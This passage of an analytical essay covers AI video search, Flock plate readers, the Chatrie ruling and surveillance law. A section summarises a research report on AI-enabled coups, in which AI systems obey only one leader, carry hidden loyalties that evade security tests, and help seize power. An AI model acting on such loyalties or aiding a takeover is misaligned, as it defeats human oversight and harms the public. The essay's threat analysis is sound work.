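The most detailed account of search in ordinary words is a Financial Times investigation from June 2026, which The Irish Times reprinted as *AI spying tools unnerve Putin as surveillance risks mount* (2026). It describes the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the opening strikes of the war. Israeli intelligence had broken into Tehran's traffic cameras and used them to learn the habits of senior officials' bodyguards. This information, together with human informants and other sources, helped establish the time and place of a meeting on February 28.

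The investigation describes software that lets an officer search video for events such as two men handing over a bag, or a car passing the same spot several times. Older tools offered a few dozen preset searches. A European official whose country uses the new software on its own cities called it "the holy grail of surveillance". The security expert Bruce Schneier has long argued that computers made it possible to collect everything about everyone, and that AI makes it possible to understand what has been collected. In *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (2026), he saw the new software as an example of AI making that understanding possible.

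It is unclear how much word search contributed to the killing. The claim that it did rests on interviews with nearly a dozen people, most of them unnamed, and the companies quoted sell the software. Alexander Bortnikov, the head of Russia's security service, said publicly that the attackers had found their victims partly through "backdoors" in Tehran's cameras, which supports the claim that the cameras were hacked but not the claim about how the footage was searched. Euro Security's *Israel used Tehran's traffic cameras for intelligence operations* (2026) adds that Israel had access for years and that one camera covered the place where the bodyguards usually parked. An analyst could learn a lot from one well-placed camera without any AI.

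Iran's experience is some evidence that analysis was the harder part. The investigation found that the Iranians had also broken into cameras in Israel but could not process the footage and got little from it. Even so, Recorded Future judged in *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) that AI had almost certainly improved Iran's surveillance and targeting by July.

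In one episode from the investigation, Israel combined aerial and ground records much as PSS had. In March the Basij, a militia loyal to the Iranian government, set up checkpoints, and many members had stopped wearing their usual camouflage jackets. Israel still identified them, using drone footage of how people moved at the checkpoints, car registrations, and pictures from traffic and dashboard cameras.

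Governments concluded that their own cameras could be used against them. Russia shut down part of the system that guards Vladimir Putin until engineers had tried to isolate it from the internet, though a Ukrainian hacker said that cameras near the Kremlin "are still working and regularly hacked". The hacker would not say whether Ukraine could analyze the footage in bulk. India's ban on Chinese cameras took effect on April 1. China has been buying software that finds footage from written prompts, which would help its police and any foreign intelligence service that gained access.

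Israel and its allies spent a year looking for Yahya Sinwar, the Hamas leader, in Gaza, a small and closely watched territory. They used software to search crowds for someone with his walk. Soldiers killed him in October 2024 in what the army called a chance encounter. The drone that filmed his last moments did not identify him, because he was wearing goggles and a scarf over his ears.

Small companies now sell the same kind of search. Conntour, with 15 employees, counts Israeli intelligence and Singapore's home affairs ministry among its clients. Airis, in Washington, offers to find people who behave like smugglers, and one of its founders claims that work that took days now takes minutes. Its system covers drones, body cameras and traffic cameras, and is part of a US Army technology program, according to CTech. Word search of drone video is therefore more than an advertising claim, but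 how well it works on the Army's footage isn't public.

### Flock Safety and the names on the ground

Flock Safety holds the largest searchable record of movement in the United States. Its more than 120,000 license plate readers log every vehicle that passes (ACLU, 2026), and thousands of police agencies in 49 states can search the results across state lines (Fortune, 2026). In August 2026 the company announced changes after documented cases of officers abusing the system, but the ACLU thought many of them fell short.

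In Oakland, California, 293 license plate readers made more than 638 million reads in 2025, according to SlashGear's *Flock Cameras Capture A Whole Lot More Than Your License Plate Number*, or about 6,000 per camera per day. The city has roughly 440,000 residents, so that is about four reads per resident per day, though many of the cars come from elsewhere. At that density, a program following a car from the air could often confirm its identity several times a day, but the readers would be much less help in identifying someone on foot.

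Flock also offers a search tool called FreeForm, in which an officer types a description. A customer quoted on the company's page *Flock FreeForm* recalls going through 6,000 results to find one car and says the tool now returns three. Police have also used it to look for people. 404 Media reviewed records of searches such as "person wearing orange vest and construction hat". Some covered hundreds of cameras at once, and a few mentioned race or signs of political affiliation. Flock says it keeps logs of searches and does not use facial recognition, but a detective with a clear picture of a face can still run it through another company's software.

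In Baltimore, people had to join the aerial, camera and plate records by hand. In March 2026 the Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026), which oversees the police in that California city, warned that proposals before it would put plate readers, fixed cameras, residents' video feeds and drones on a single platform run by Flock.

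## 2021–2026: legal and technical limits on searching the record

The Fourth Circuit's ruling on Baltimore's planes left open how long police may point an ordinary camera at one place. Three weeks later, in July 2021, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin considered that question in United States v. Tuggle. Federal agents had used three cameras on utility poles to record the house of a suspected methamphetamine dealer in Mattoon, Illinois, day and night for about 18 months. The judges held that the agents needed no warrant because any passerby could have watched the front of the house. The cameras also lost track of Tuggle whenever he drove away, so they missed most of his life.

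Judge Joel Flaum, who wrote the opinion, was uneasy about the result. He pointed out that a test based on what people reasonably expect protects them less as surveillance spreads, because they stop expecting privacy. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

Under these two rulings, police could watch one house for as long as they liked but could not freely access a record of a whole city. A large network of fixed cameras falls between these two cases.

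### Norfolk's plate readers

Norfolk, Virginia, lies within the Fourth Circuit, so the Baltimore ruling bound the federal judge who heard Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington's challenge to the city's plate readers. In *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia describes 176 Flock cameras in 75 clusters, plus 43 cameras whose private owners share their data with the police. In four and a half months, the cameras had photographed Schmidt's car about 475 times and Arrington's about 325 times.

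Police had never looked up either driver's plate, but Judge Mark Davis held that both could sue over the collection itself. Judge Bennett had said the same about Baltimore's planes. On January 27, 2026, Davis nevertheless ruled for the city. He thought plate readers could become too intrusive at some point, but that Norfolk's had not yet done so.

The system read each driver's full plate two or three times a day. On days with several readings, they averaged about 45 to 50 minutes and roughly three miles apart. Virginia lets police keep the data for 21 days, so the database would hold between 42 and 63 sightings of each car. One of Baltimore's planes would have recorded 600 positions in a ten-minute drive. It would also have shown what happened between two plate readings, such as a stop at a clinic, most of which the plate readers miss.

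The city also argued that 75 camera clusters cover a tiny share of Norfolk's road, which totals about 1,700 miles. This argument is weak because the police put the cameras at busy intersections, freeway ramps and the main ways into the city, and considered how easily a criminal could avoid them. The share of trips they record must be far higher than the share of road they cover.

Davis cited Judge Wilkinson's dissent in the Baltimore case on the value of letting cities experiment, although the majority had rejected that argument. He added that courts could not simply defer to whatever limits a legislature chose. The Institute for Justice, the law firm that represents the drivers, announced an appeal the same day in *Hampton Roads Residents Will Appeal Court Decision Upholding Norfolk's License Plate Reader* (2026). In a brief filed that April, NYU Law (2026) cited a Colorado case that ended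 in a $1.9 million settlement after police held a family at gunpoint. The Fourth Circuit had not ruled by October.

### Two hours of one phone

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie v. United States* gave the drivers a much better argument. The case began in 2019, when a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Security footage appeared to show him talking on a phone. Police sent Google a "geofence" warrant, which orders a company to report the phones that were inside a given area at a given time. Google's Location History service was recording the locations of many users' phones about every two minutes, to within about 20 meters.

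Google first gave police a list, without names, of the 19 users who had been within 150 meters of the credit union in the half hour before or after the robbery. Police then picked nine, and Google supplied their movements over two hours, wherever they had gone. Finally, police asked for the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

Six of the nine justices agreed that this was a search. The government had argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search, since Carpenter had concerned a week or more. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, answered that even a single trip to a psychiatrist or a criminal defense lawyer can be private. She also rejected the idea that the Fourth Amendment applies only after police have learned a certain amount, because an officer who opens someone's front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house.

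Kagan's third reason applies most directly to aerial records. Police chose their two hours from a database that covered everyone, all the time, and Kagan wrote that this gave the government "a virtual panopticon". A panopticon is a prison where guards can look into any cell at any moment without the prisoners knowing. In her view, being able to pick out the useful hours afterward increases the government's power, so it cannot serve as a limit.

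### What Chatrie means for pictures from the air

Judge Bennett, Judge Wilkinson and the city of Baltimore had all relied on the argument that analysts followed people only for hours. That argument now fails for phones, and it would be hard to make for planes, because PSS also chose those hours from a complete archive. Chatrie supports the Fourth Circuit's decision to judge the whole archive rather than the track that police took from it.

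Aerial images can also record a person's location more often and more precisely. Google's service typically logged a phone 720 times a day, while a plane taking one image a second can log a person 43,200 times in 12 hours, to within about a meter. Kagan stressed that police could search Google's data with almost no effort. Searching PSS's images took more work in 2020, because analysts traced people by hand. As tracking software improves, aerial archives become more like the kind of database that worried her.

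Other parts of the opinion help the police. In Knotts, the Court had let officers follow a car with a radio beeper. Kagan distinguished that case because the beeper was rudimentary technology and because the car had stayed on public roads, while a phone goes with its owner into homes and doctors' offices. An aerial archive is not rudimentary, so the first ground favors residents. But a plane records only what happens outdoors, so a police department could rely on the second. Flock was already doing so in July, according to The Record's *License plate cameras may be next target after Supreme Court reins in*, arguing that its cameras photograph vehicles in public view, whereas Google's data followed people into private places.

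Residents could reply, as the Fourth Circuit did, that tracks usually lead to somebody's home. That reply is limited, because the plane shows only that a dot reached the door, which a neighbor could also have seen, whereas a phone can show which floor of a building someone is on.

Kagan also compared Location History to a personal journal, because users look up their own past trips in it. Nobody uses police aerial images that way. Justice Neil Gorsuch, the sixth vote, relied entirely on a similar argument, that the data was Chatrie's property. He saw no good explanation of why tracking someone digitally for an hour or two was a search if an officer could tail the same person for as long. A picture of a street belongs to whoever took it, so Gorsuch might well vote the other way in an aerial case. If he joined the three dissenters, residents would need all five justices of the majority to win.

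Finally, the Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid, and sent that question back to the Fourth Circuit. PSS's work resembled a geofence search because it began with everyone near a shooting and narrowed down to names. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* notes that another federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, regards every geofence warrant as an unconstitutional "general warrant", and that Chatrie seems to leave that view intact. If the Fourth Circuit agreed, police probably could not start from a crime scene and search an aerial archive for suspects, even with a judge's approval, though they might still trace a suspect they had already identified.

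Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson would have gone further than the majority and held the second and third steps unlawful. She noted that police first asked for wider data on all 19 users and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. In Baltimore, the company that held the images worked for the police, so there was no independent company to insist on a narrower search.

### The dissents

Justice Samuel Alito had written in the Jones case that four weeks of tracking was surely long enough to count as a search, but he thought the two hours in Chatrie were surely not. He read Carpenter as resting on how long the records ran, whether they reached into private places, and whether people had any real choice about creating them. The data in Chatrie was brief, centered on a public place, and existed because Chatrie had turned on an optional service. Alito also relied on the older rule that people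 who give information to a business accept the risk that it will reach the police.

His test would give a mixed result for Baltimore. A track of one afternoon is short and shows mostly public movements. But residents could avoid the planes' cameras only by staying indoors, and they had not shared their movements with any business, so the older rule would not apply.

Alito complained that the majority's approach depends only on whether a technology unknown in "an earlier age" makes location information easy to get. If he described that approach correctly, it would cover an aerial archive. Kagan formally limited the holding to phones, but Alito expected that limit to weaken over time.

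Alito also called the opinion advisory. Google moved Location History onto users' own phones in July 2025 and says it can no longer answer geofence warrants. Alito is probably right that Chatrie will stay convicted, because courts usually admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a warrant that later proves invalid. But the Court would rarely get to explain the law on new technology if it always waited for a defendant who could benefit.

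In a single paragraph, Justice Amy Coney Barrett accepted Carpenter and did not object to hearing the case, but she thought Chatrie could not expect privacy in "data about his public movements" that he had voluntarily disclosed to Google. A lawyer defending an aerial program would stress that it records public movements, and residents would reply that they had disclosed nothing.

### Plate readers after Chatrie

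Lower courts have begun to apply the ruling, and they disagree. In August a federal judge in Mississippi cited it in rejecting "tower dumps", in which police obtain records of every phone that connected to a cell tower (Smalley, 2026, *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence*).

On October 1, Sara Hill, a federal judge in Oklahoma, threw out plate-reader evidence. A Tulsa County deputy had looked up a car in Flock's national database because it had a California plate, and found about 50 sightings in several states over a month. He then stopped the car, searched it and found methamphetamine. Hill held that he needed a warrant for the database search. She acknowledged that plate readers reveal less than phones do, but objected that police could record everyone's movements for no particular reason and use the records whenever convenient.

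The judge also warned that plate readers could spread until they resembled "a fleet of drones hovering over an entire city", as Sanders (2026) reports in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*. She evidently expected readers to agree that watching a city from above would go too far.

In late November Judge Bill Lewis, in Alabama, was not persuaded by her reasoning. The defendant in his case was accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex. Lewis wrote that he could not speculate about what Flock might become, that its cameras provide only snapshots, and that a driver has to pass one to appear in the database. A police department that flew planes could not rely on the last two points, because planes can record a car wherever it goes outdoors.

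| Record | Location accurate to | How often | Follows people indoors | Court's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone company records (Carpenter) | One-eighth to four square miles | 101 times a day | Yes | Search |
| Google Location History (Chatrie) | About 20 meters | About 720 times a day | Yes | Search |
| Baltimore's planes | About a meter | Every second, in daylight | No | Search when police open the data |
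| Norfolk plate readers | The camera's location | 2 to 3 times a day | No | Not a search |
| Flock database, Oklahoma case | The camera's location | About 50 times in a month | No | Search |

The number of sightings does not explain the opposite results, since the Norfolk and Oklahoma databases held roughly the same number per car each month. One difference is that the Oklahoma deputy had looked up the driver's history, while Norfolk's police had never looked up the two plaintiffs. Another is that Davis ruled five months before Chatrie was decided.

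Appeals courts will have to resolve this. Besides the Norfolk case, the Sixth Circuit is considering the appeal of Lawrence Sturdivant, whom prosecutors charged with a series of robberies after police searched plate-reader databases. In *United States v. Sturdivant*, the trial judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of Ohio called the issue a "close and difficult constitutional question." *We're Asking an Appeals Court to Require a Warrant for ALPR Searches* (Crocker, 2026) describes a brief that EFF and the ACLU filed in that appeal in November. The court that decided *Tuggle* is also due to rule on Illinois's plate readers (Bilyk, 2026, *Chicago appeals court to weigh in on fate of IL license plate*). These rulings may apply fairly directly to aircraft, because Flock markets its police drones as flying plate readers (Nott, *Drones and License Plate Readers*).

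In *After Chatrie, the Real Fight Over Digital Privacy Is Just Beginning* (2026), Christy Lopez, a law professor and former Justice Department official, doubts that judges will keep Chatrie's protection strong. They will mostly apply it when defendants ask them to exclude evidence, so nearly every search they review will have found something. Lopez expects them to narrow the right gradually, in cases where the prosecution is sympathetic, and therefore puts more hope in legislatures.

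### State and city laws

Virginia's law, which took effect in July 2025, cut the time Norfolk's police keep plate data from 30 days to 21 and allows them to share it only with other agencies in the state. Utah generally requires a warrant for geofence data. State law can also exclude evidence that federal courts would allow. KGOU's *Oklahoma lawmaker warns against AI license plate tech helping criminals* (2024) describes a case in which a judge refused to admit plate-reader data because Oklahoma law did not permit its use in that prosecution.

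Many states restrict police drones, but their laws often would not cover the surveillance flights in Baltimore. Florida generally requires a warrant before police use a drone to gather evidence, with exceptions that include emergencies and large crowds. Illinois has a similar law. Both define a drone as an aircraft without a human operator on board, and PSS's planes had pilots. A legislature that wanted to regulate wide-area surveillance would have to write a law that applied to the recording, whatever aircraft was used.

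Some cities instead regulate how they acquire surveillance technology. Oakland requires its council to approve new surveillance technology, including equipment that the city gets for free. A similar rule would have required a council vote in Baltimore, where a gift let PSS and its donors proceed without one. But cities can also weaken these rules. San Francisco adopted one in 2019, and in 2024 its voters let police try new surveillance tools for up to a year before submitting a policy for approval.

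Local politics has probably done more than the courts so far to limit these searches. Tokson (2026) reports in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* that more than 80 cities have canceled plate-reader contracts or declined to renew them, amid protests and cases of officers using the systems to stalk women. Supporters of the cameras cite studies that found fewer car thefts. A city that cancels its contract has no vote on its neighbors' cameras, which can still record its residents when they drive past.

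### Bought data, private planes and foreign cities

Chatrie concerned data that police had demanded from Google under a warrant, and the Court did not say whether police need a warrant to buy similar data from a broker. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it bought phone location data without warrants and did not read Carpenter as covering purchases. A bill to stop this, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, passed the House in 2024 but never became law. A version of it was pending in August 2026 as part of Senate Bill 4082.

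The same legal gap would cover a private aerial archive. The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government and those who work for it, as PSS did in Baltimore. A company that flew over a city for its own business, sold traffic data to insurers and later offered police a subscription could argue that it had never worked for the police. Federal aviation rules govern where the plane may fly but put few limits on how long the owner may keep the pictures.

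Foreigners abroad have almost no protection from American courts. In United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not apply when American agents searched a Mexican citizen's houses in Mexico. The people whom Constant Hawk and Gorgon Stare recorded could not have sued as Baltimore's residents did. The main rules on American intelligence collection overseas come from an executive order, which the president can rewrite. A government can therefore build a city-wide archive and the software to search it most easily abroad, and the software works just as well at home.

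### Could the police switch the control off?

Deletion is the simplest control, since nobody can search images that no longer exist. Its strength depends on who sets the deadline. Baltimore's 45-day limit was in a contract, and the police suspended it with an instruction to their contractor. Norfolk's police cannot extend the 21-day limit set by state law, but they can download data from Flock's system, and the limit does not erase the downloads.

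AI creates another way around a deadline. If 5,000 people and vehicles are moving in view, 12 hours of flying produces

5,000 × 43,200 = 216 million positions.

If each recorded position took 16 bytes, enough for an object's number, the time and two coordinates, a day's tracks would take up about 3.5 gigabytes. Baltimore's planes sent down that much imagery in about a minute. A department could delete every picture on schedule and still keep years of everyone's movements on one hard drive, unless the deletion rule also covered tracks and any other data software had extracted from the images.

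A warrant requirement puts the decision in a judge's hands, which police cannot easily change, but judges are not always demanding. Google objected to about 3,000 geofence warrants as too broad, all of them signed by judges, and police did not pursue some 2,500 of those. A larger weakness is that usually no technical barrier enforces the requirement. An officer without a warrant can still open the record, and the penalty is that a court may exclude the evidence. That hardly matters to an officer who wants to stalk a former partner or find out whom a journalist has met, and who never intends to go to court.

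Logs are meant to catch that kind of misuse, but they work only if someone outside the agency that made the search reads them. In May 2025 Texas authorities searched 83,000 plate readers across the country, including some in states where abortion is legal, for a woman who they said had given herself an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared she would bleed to death. 404 Media learned of the search from the records of police departments elsewhere whose cameras were included, so the Texas office could not have hidden it by withholding its own log. Logs can also lead to punishment. According to a July 2026 headline on the Institute for Justice's list of news coverage, Georgia had arrested at least 20 officials for misusing Flock's database.

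Split custody would put a technical lock behind the legal rule. The camera would encrypt the images before they left the plane, and no single party would hold the key. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key *s* becomes one end of a line:

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *ax*,

where *a* is a random number and the arithmetic wraps around at a large prime. The police get the point *f*(1), a court gets *f*(2) and the public defender gets *f*(3). Any two points fix the line and therefore reveal *s* = *f*(0). One point alone reveals nothing, because a line can run through it from any possible value of *s*. The police would have to persuade the court or the defenders each time, and defenders could get footage with the court's help even if the police objected.

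Separate keys could also keep each search small. Suppose a system had one key for each one-megapixel tile of the image and each hour of a 12-hour day. With 192 tiles, that makes 2,304 keys, and a warrant covering nine tiles around a shooting for one hour would unlock 0.4 percent of the day's footage. Following a car out of those tiles would take more keys, so the judge would have to allow for that in advance. Tracking software needs unencrypted images, so it would have to run before encryption, and its tracks would need to be encrypted the same way.

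The police could not switch this off for images they already held in encrypted form. But they could keep copies of whatever they had lawfully opened, and whoever controls the aircraft could stop encrypting images from future flights. No American police department appears to run its surveillance archive this way.

An outside auditor can detect some of these evasions, as the Policing Project did in Baltimore. But its auditors depended on what the police and the company agreed to provide, and published their findings after the last flight. An audit is hard to stop only if the auditor has a legal right of access, its own budget and permission to publish.

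It also has to reach the vendor, because the police may not know how their own system works. In March 2026 a resident asked the police at the College of William & Mary, in Virginia, how they shared data from their Flock cameras. The chief, Don Butler, passed the question to the company. *Inside Virginia's city halls, concerns, confusion rise with Flock surveillance protests* (Falayi, 2026) reports that a Flock vice president sent back talking points to copy and paste, which did not directly answer the question.

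### What AI companies have refused

A company that supplies the AI can write limits into its terms of use. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic kept its two limits, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The Pentagon also declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The company sued, and the first courts to consider the measures disagreed about whether to suspend them.

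The request to allow "any lawful purpose" would have included searching data that the government had bought, since no court has held that such searches need a warrant. Anthropic's limit therefore applied to some searches on which Chatrie left the law unsettled.

This did not restrain the Pentagon for long, because OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department almost at once. OpenAI said its contract also ruled out domestic surveillance of Americans, but the wording covered only intentional surveillance. Courts can stop the government from punishing a supplier but can't make it keep buying from one whose terms it dislikes.

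Suppliers' terms of use also cover only part of the work. A department needs a language model to ask questions in ordinary words, but programs that detect vehicles and link them into tracks are much smaller, and researchers publish many of them openly. Anyone who downloads one can run it on their own computers, where no supplier can cut off access.

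## Could such a system give a small group lasting control?

Suppose a group gets past the courts, the auditors and the AI suppliers, and runs both the aircraft and the search software itself. The argument that it could then hold on to power has four steps:

1. AI search does the work of most analysts, so few people are in a position to refuse an order or leak it.
2. The record exposes the group's opponents, journalists' sources and private meetings.
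3. This knowledge deters opponents, or lets the group arrest, blackmail or dismiss them.
4. The group therefore stays in power.

Whether such a system could keep a small group in power depends largely on how people react to government surveillance and on what causes governments to fall. The best evidence on both comes from China and the former East Germany, but none of it concerns surveillance from aircraft.

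### AI-enabled coups

Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, published a detailed report in 2025 on how AI could let a few people take over a country. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that even dictators depend on other people. They need soldiers to fight, officials to administer and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people may refuse.

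"AI-Enabled Coups: How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power" describes three ways in which AI could end a leader's dependence on the cooperation of soldiers and officials. A leader could replace them with AI systems that obey only that leader. A developer could give AI systems a hidden loyalty that security tests miss. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design and political strategy. Each of these makes the others easier. For example, the head of an AI company could replace its researchers with obedient AI, order it to hide a loyalty in the next generation of models, and wait for the military to buy them.

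Surveillance plays only a small part in this account, and aerial surveillance plays none. Forethought mentions surveillance, censorship and propaganda among the things loyal AI could do for a government. In one of its fictional scenarios, a head of state watches the population and prosecutes opponents selectively. The most relevant point is that governments often have legal powers they lack the staff to use, and cheap AI labor would let a leader use them to the full, including against chosen opponents. Baltimore's police had such a limit in 2020, when analysts could have traced only about 0.1 percent of the movement the planes recorded.

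The two kinds of system also need very different technology. Forethought is concerned with AI that surpasses the best human experts and with robots that can replace soldiers. A searchable aerial archive needs only cameras, tracking software and a language model, so a group could have one well before it could do without soldiers. Until then, the group would know a great deal about its opponents but still need other people to act against them.

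### Bostrom's case for watching everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a reason to want far more surveillance. He imagines that scientists discover an easy way for almost anyone to destroy a city. A few of the world's billions of people would do it. Police mostly act after a crime, which would be too late, so the only protection might be to watch everybody all the time.

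Bostrom describes a possible system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software interprets the recordings as they arrive, and a human officer looks at anything suspicious. He calculated that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 percent of its economic output. He did not recommend building the system now, and he acknowledged that it could help despots protect themselves from rebellion. Even a government that built it in good faith, for his reasons, could leave it to a successor with other purposes.

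An aerial archive would offer little protection against the danger Bostrom describes. Someone building a weapon would do it indoors, out of a plane's view, though Bostrom's tags could still record their hands. After an attack, police could use the archive to trace the attacker's car back to a house, but this would help only if the attacker planned to strike again or had accomplices. A city that bought planes for this purpose would gain very little safety while taking on much of the political risk of pervasive monitoring.

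### How many people would have to know?

In its last years the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 employees and more than 170,000 informers, together roughly one for every 60 inhabitants. PSS ran the AIR program with 25 to 30 trackers and analysts, or about one for every 20,000 residents of Baltimore. The comparison overstates the planes' advantage, because informers also reported what people said. Still, it gives an idea of how much labor cameras save even before software does the tracking.

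A smaller staff makes a secret easier to keep. Suppose that each person who knows it has a 0.1 percent chance of telling an outsider in any year. If *n* people know it for *t* years, the chance that nobody talks is

0.999^(*nt*).

Over ten years, this is less than 0.01 percent for 1,000 people, about 74 percent for 30 people and about 97 percent for three.

Real leaks are less regular than this. Baltimore's flights became public in 2016 because PSS's founder cooperated with a reporter. The person with the most control over a program can be the one who wants publicity for it. People can also see planes from the ground, as hobbyists did when they spotted the Predators over Los Angeles.

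Software would probably do more to hide whom the group is following than to hide the program. The aircraft would still need pilots and mechanics, and the computers would need technicians, but none of them would have to know who was being followed. In Baltimore, a request to follow someone involved at least a detective and the analysts who did the tracing, and any of them could have objected if the target had been a journalist.

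China offers some evidence that AI reduces the need for police. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that local police there hired fewer people in the year after they bought facial recognition software, and that a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This change in hiring leaves most of the existing force in place.

### What movements give away

Bruce Schneier distinguishes surveillance, which records where people go and whom they meet, from spying, which records what they say. He argues that AI makes mass spying possible because software can summarize conversations that nobody would have time to listen to. An aerial archive allows only surveillance, since it has no sound and doesn't show what happens indoors.

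Knowing who meets whom can be enough to find the important people in a movement. The sociologist Kieran Healy demonstrated this in 2013 with the membership lists of seven clubs and committees in Boston from just before the American Revolution, which held 254 names. He made a table *A* with a row for each person and a column for each group, putting 1 for a member and 0 for everyone else. Multiplying the table by a copy of itself with rows and columns swapped,

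*S* = *AA*ᵀ,

gives the number of groups that each pair of people shared. Healy then calculated who most often connected people who had no direct link to each other. Paul Revere came first, without a word of anything he had said or written.

Software could fill in the same table from aerial tracks, with houses in place of clubs. It would enter a 1 whenever a track led from someone's home to a house where a meeting took place. But a tenants' committee and a poker night look the same from the air, and a track that jumped to the wrong car would add a false member. The group could use the archive to choose whom to investigate, but it would then need a phone tap or an informer to learn what the meetings were about.

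The archive would be better at identifying a journalist's source. Suppose a reporter drives to a parking lot at noon and another car pulls up alongside for ten minutes. The software would only have to trace that car back from a known place and time to the office or house it came from, which is much easier than finding one person in a whole city's record.

A source who knew about the planes could meet the reporter in a busy shopping center, take a train or wait until dark. Infrared cameras could see in the dark, but not through a roof. So the record would be most dangerous to people who did not expect to be watched, like the people of Baltimore in 2016.

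### Does surveillance reduce opposition?

The strongest evidence that AI surveillance suppresses opposition comes from the same study of Chinese facial recognition. Beraja and colleagues collected 9,267 news reports of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and compared them with police purchases of AI in 344 prefectures, the level of government below the province. Police buy AI in response to unrest, so simply checking whether places with more AI had less unrest would not show whether AI suppresses it.

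The researchers got around this by using the weather, which the police cannot influence. On days when there is unrest somewhere in China, certain weather makes that unrest more likely to spread to a given prefecture. The same weather led to less unrest where police already had more AI. An increase of one standard deviation in past police purchases of AI cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter.

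That estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range from almost no reduction to about a half. The reduction was larger, at more than half, where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone had no detectable effect, which suggests that footage does little to control people until someone or some software can identify the people in it.

Beraja and colleagues also checked AI bought by schools, hospitals and other public bodies. It made no clear difference to unrest, so the result is probably not explained by well-run places buying more technology and having fewer protests. But police still chose how much AI to buy, and something else about the places that bought most could explain part of the result. Only about a quarter of the events were protests, and the rest were demands, such as calls for a change of policy, and threats, such as boycotts. The researchers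 wrote that they did not believe China's stability rested mainly on AI.

Another of their findings bears on how long such control could last. Companies that won police contracts after local unrest produced about 49 percent more software two years later, and became three times as likely to start exporting. The government's spending on control therefore seems to have paid for better tools, some of which went to other countries.

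### From welfare to arrests

Better information can also change how a government keeps people quiet. The political scientist Xu Xu argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2020) that dictators usually cannot tell their determined opponents from people with ordinary grievances, because both hide what they think. They therefore have to keep everybody reasonably content, for instance with welfare and schools. If surveillance identifies the determined opponents, the government can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

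An invented example shows how much this depends on accuracy. A city has 600,000 residents, of whom 600 are organizing against the government. Keeping everyone content costs $10 per resident, or $6 million. Detaining a person costs $2,000. The software flags 90 percent of the organizers, but it also flags 1 percent of everyone else. That makes

540 + 5,994 = 6,534 detentions,

at a cost of about $13 million, so welfare is cheaper. If the software wrongly flags only 0.1 percent, there are 1,139 detentions, at about $2.3 million, and a government that cares only about cost will choose arrests.

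Xu tested the theory on the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police system that began with population databases, internet monitoring and identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and ticket offices. Street cameras came later. Counties completed the system at different times, so Xu could compare changes in counties that had finished with changes in those that had not. Xu did this using the budgets of about 2,860 counties from 1994 to 2007 and 4,531 political detentions from 2006 to 2017. Once the system was in place, political arrests and spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose, while spending on welfare and other public goods fell.

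This fits the theory well, but the comparisons have weaknesses. For the first phase, counties counted as finished if they were in one of about 40 prefectures that the police ministry had praised for excellent work, and their police may have been improving in other ways at the same time. The data include only detentions that human rights groups had learned of, which averaged 1.5 per county over twelve years, with 256 in one county. More arrests also show that the government repressed more people, but not whether it faced less opposition afterward.

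In later work, Xu (2022) reports that digital surveillance discourages political participation, based on experiments, a national survey and the aftermath of a 2015 explosion in the port of Tianjin. Xu also expects such surveillance to spread without much resistance because people barely notice it. However, Chen and Zhan (2025) argue in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* that reactions depend on how intrusive a measure is and on whether people realize that its purpose is control. They ran two survey experiments with more than 2,000 people in China on four measures, including cameras in public places.

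The effect may also wear off. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that monitoring makes people follow everyday rules, but that they get used to it and learn how rarely anyone punishes them. They write about routine obedience, and an organizer facing prison may not relax in the same way. But if they are right, a ruler who wanted fear to last would need staff to keep punishing people.

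### What the Stasi left behind

Surveillance can harm a society long after the government that carried it out has fallen. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) compares parts of East Germany where the Stasi used many informers with parts where it used fewer. Informers might have been more common where people were already distrustful, so the study compares otherwise similar places on either side of administrative borders, where different Stasi offices were in charge. Decades later, people in the places with more informers trusted each other and institutions less, earned less, and were more likely to be unemployed and less likely to be self-employed.

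This is some evidence that surveillance disables opposition, since people who don't trust each other are harder to organize. But the damage may well have come from the informers themselves, who were colleagues, neighbors and sometimes relatives. A camera in a plane doesn't require anyone to betray a friend, so it could leave much more trust intact, and people who trust each other can still plan a protest indoors.

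### Heavily watched governments that fell

On August 31, 1989, the head of the Stasi, Erich Mielke, asked his senior officers whether an uprising like that of June 17, 1953 was about to break out. A colonel assured him that it was not, and said their job was to prevent one. On October 9 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The authorities had assembled thousands of police, soldiers and factory militiamen, but they did not attack. The Berlin Wall opened a month later, and in January 1990 protesters occupied the Stasi's headquarters.

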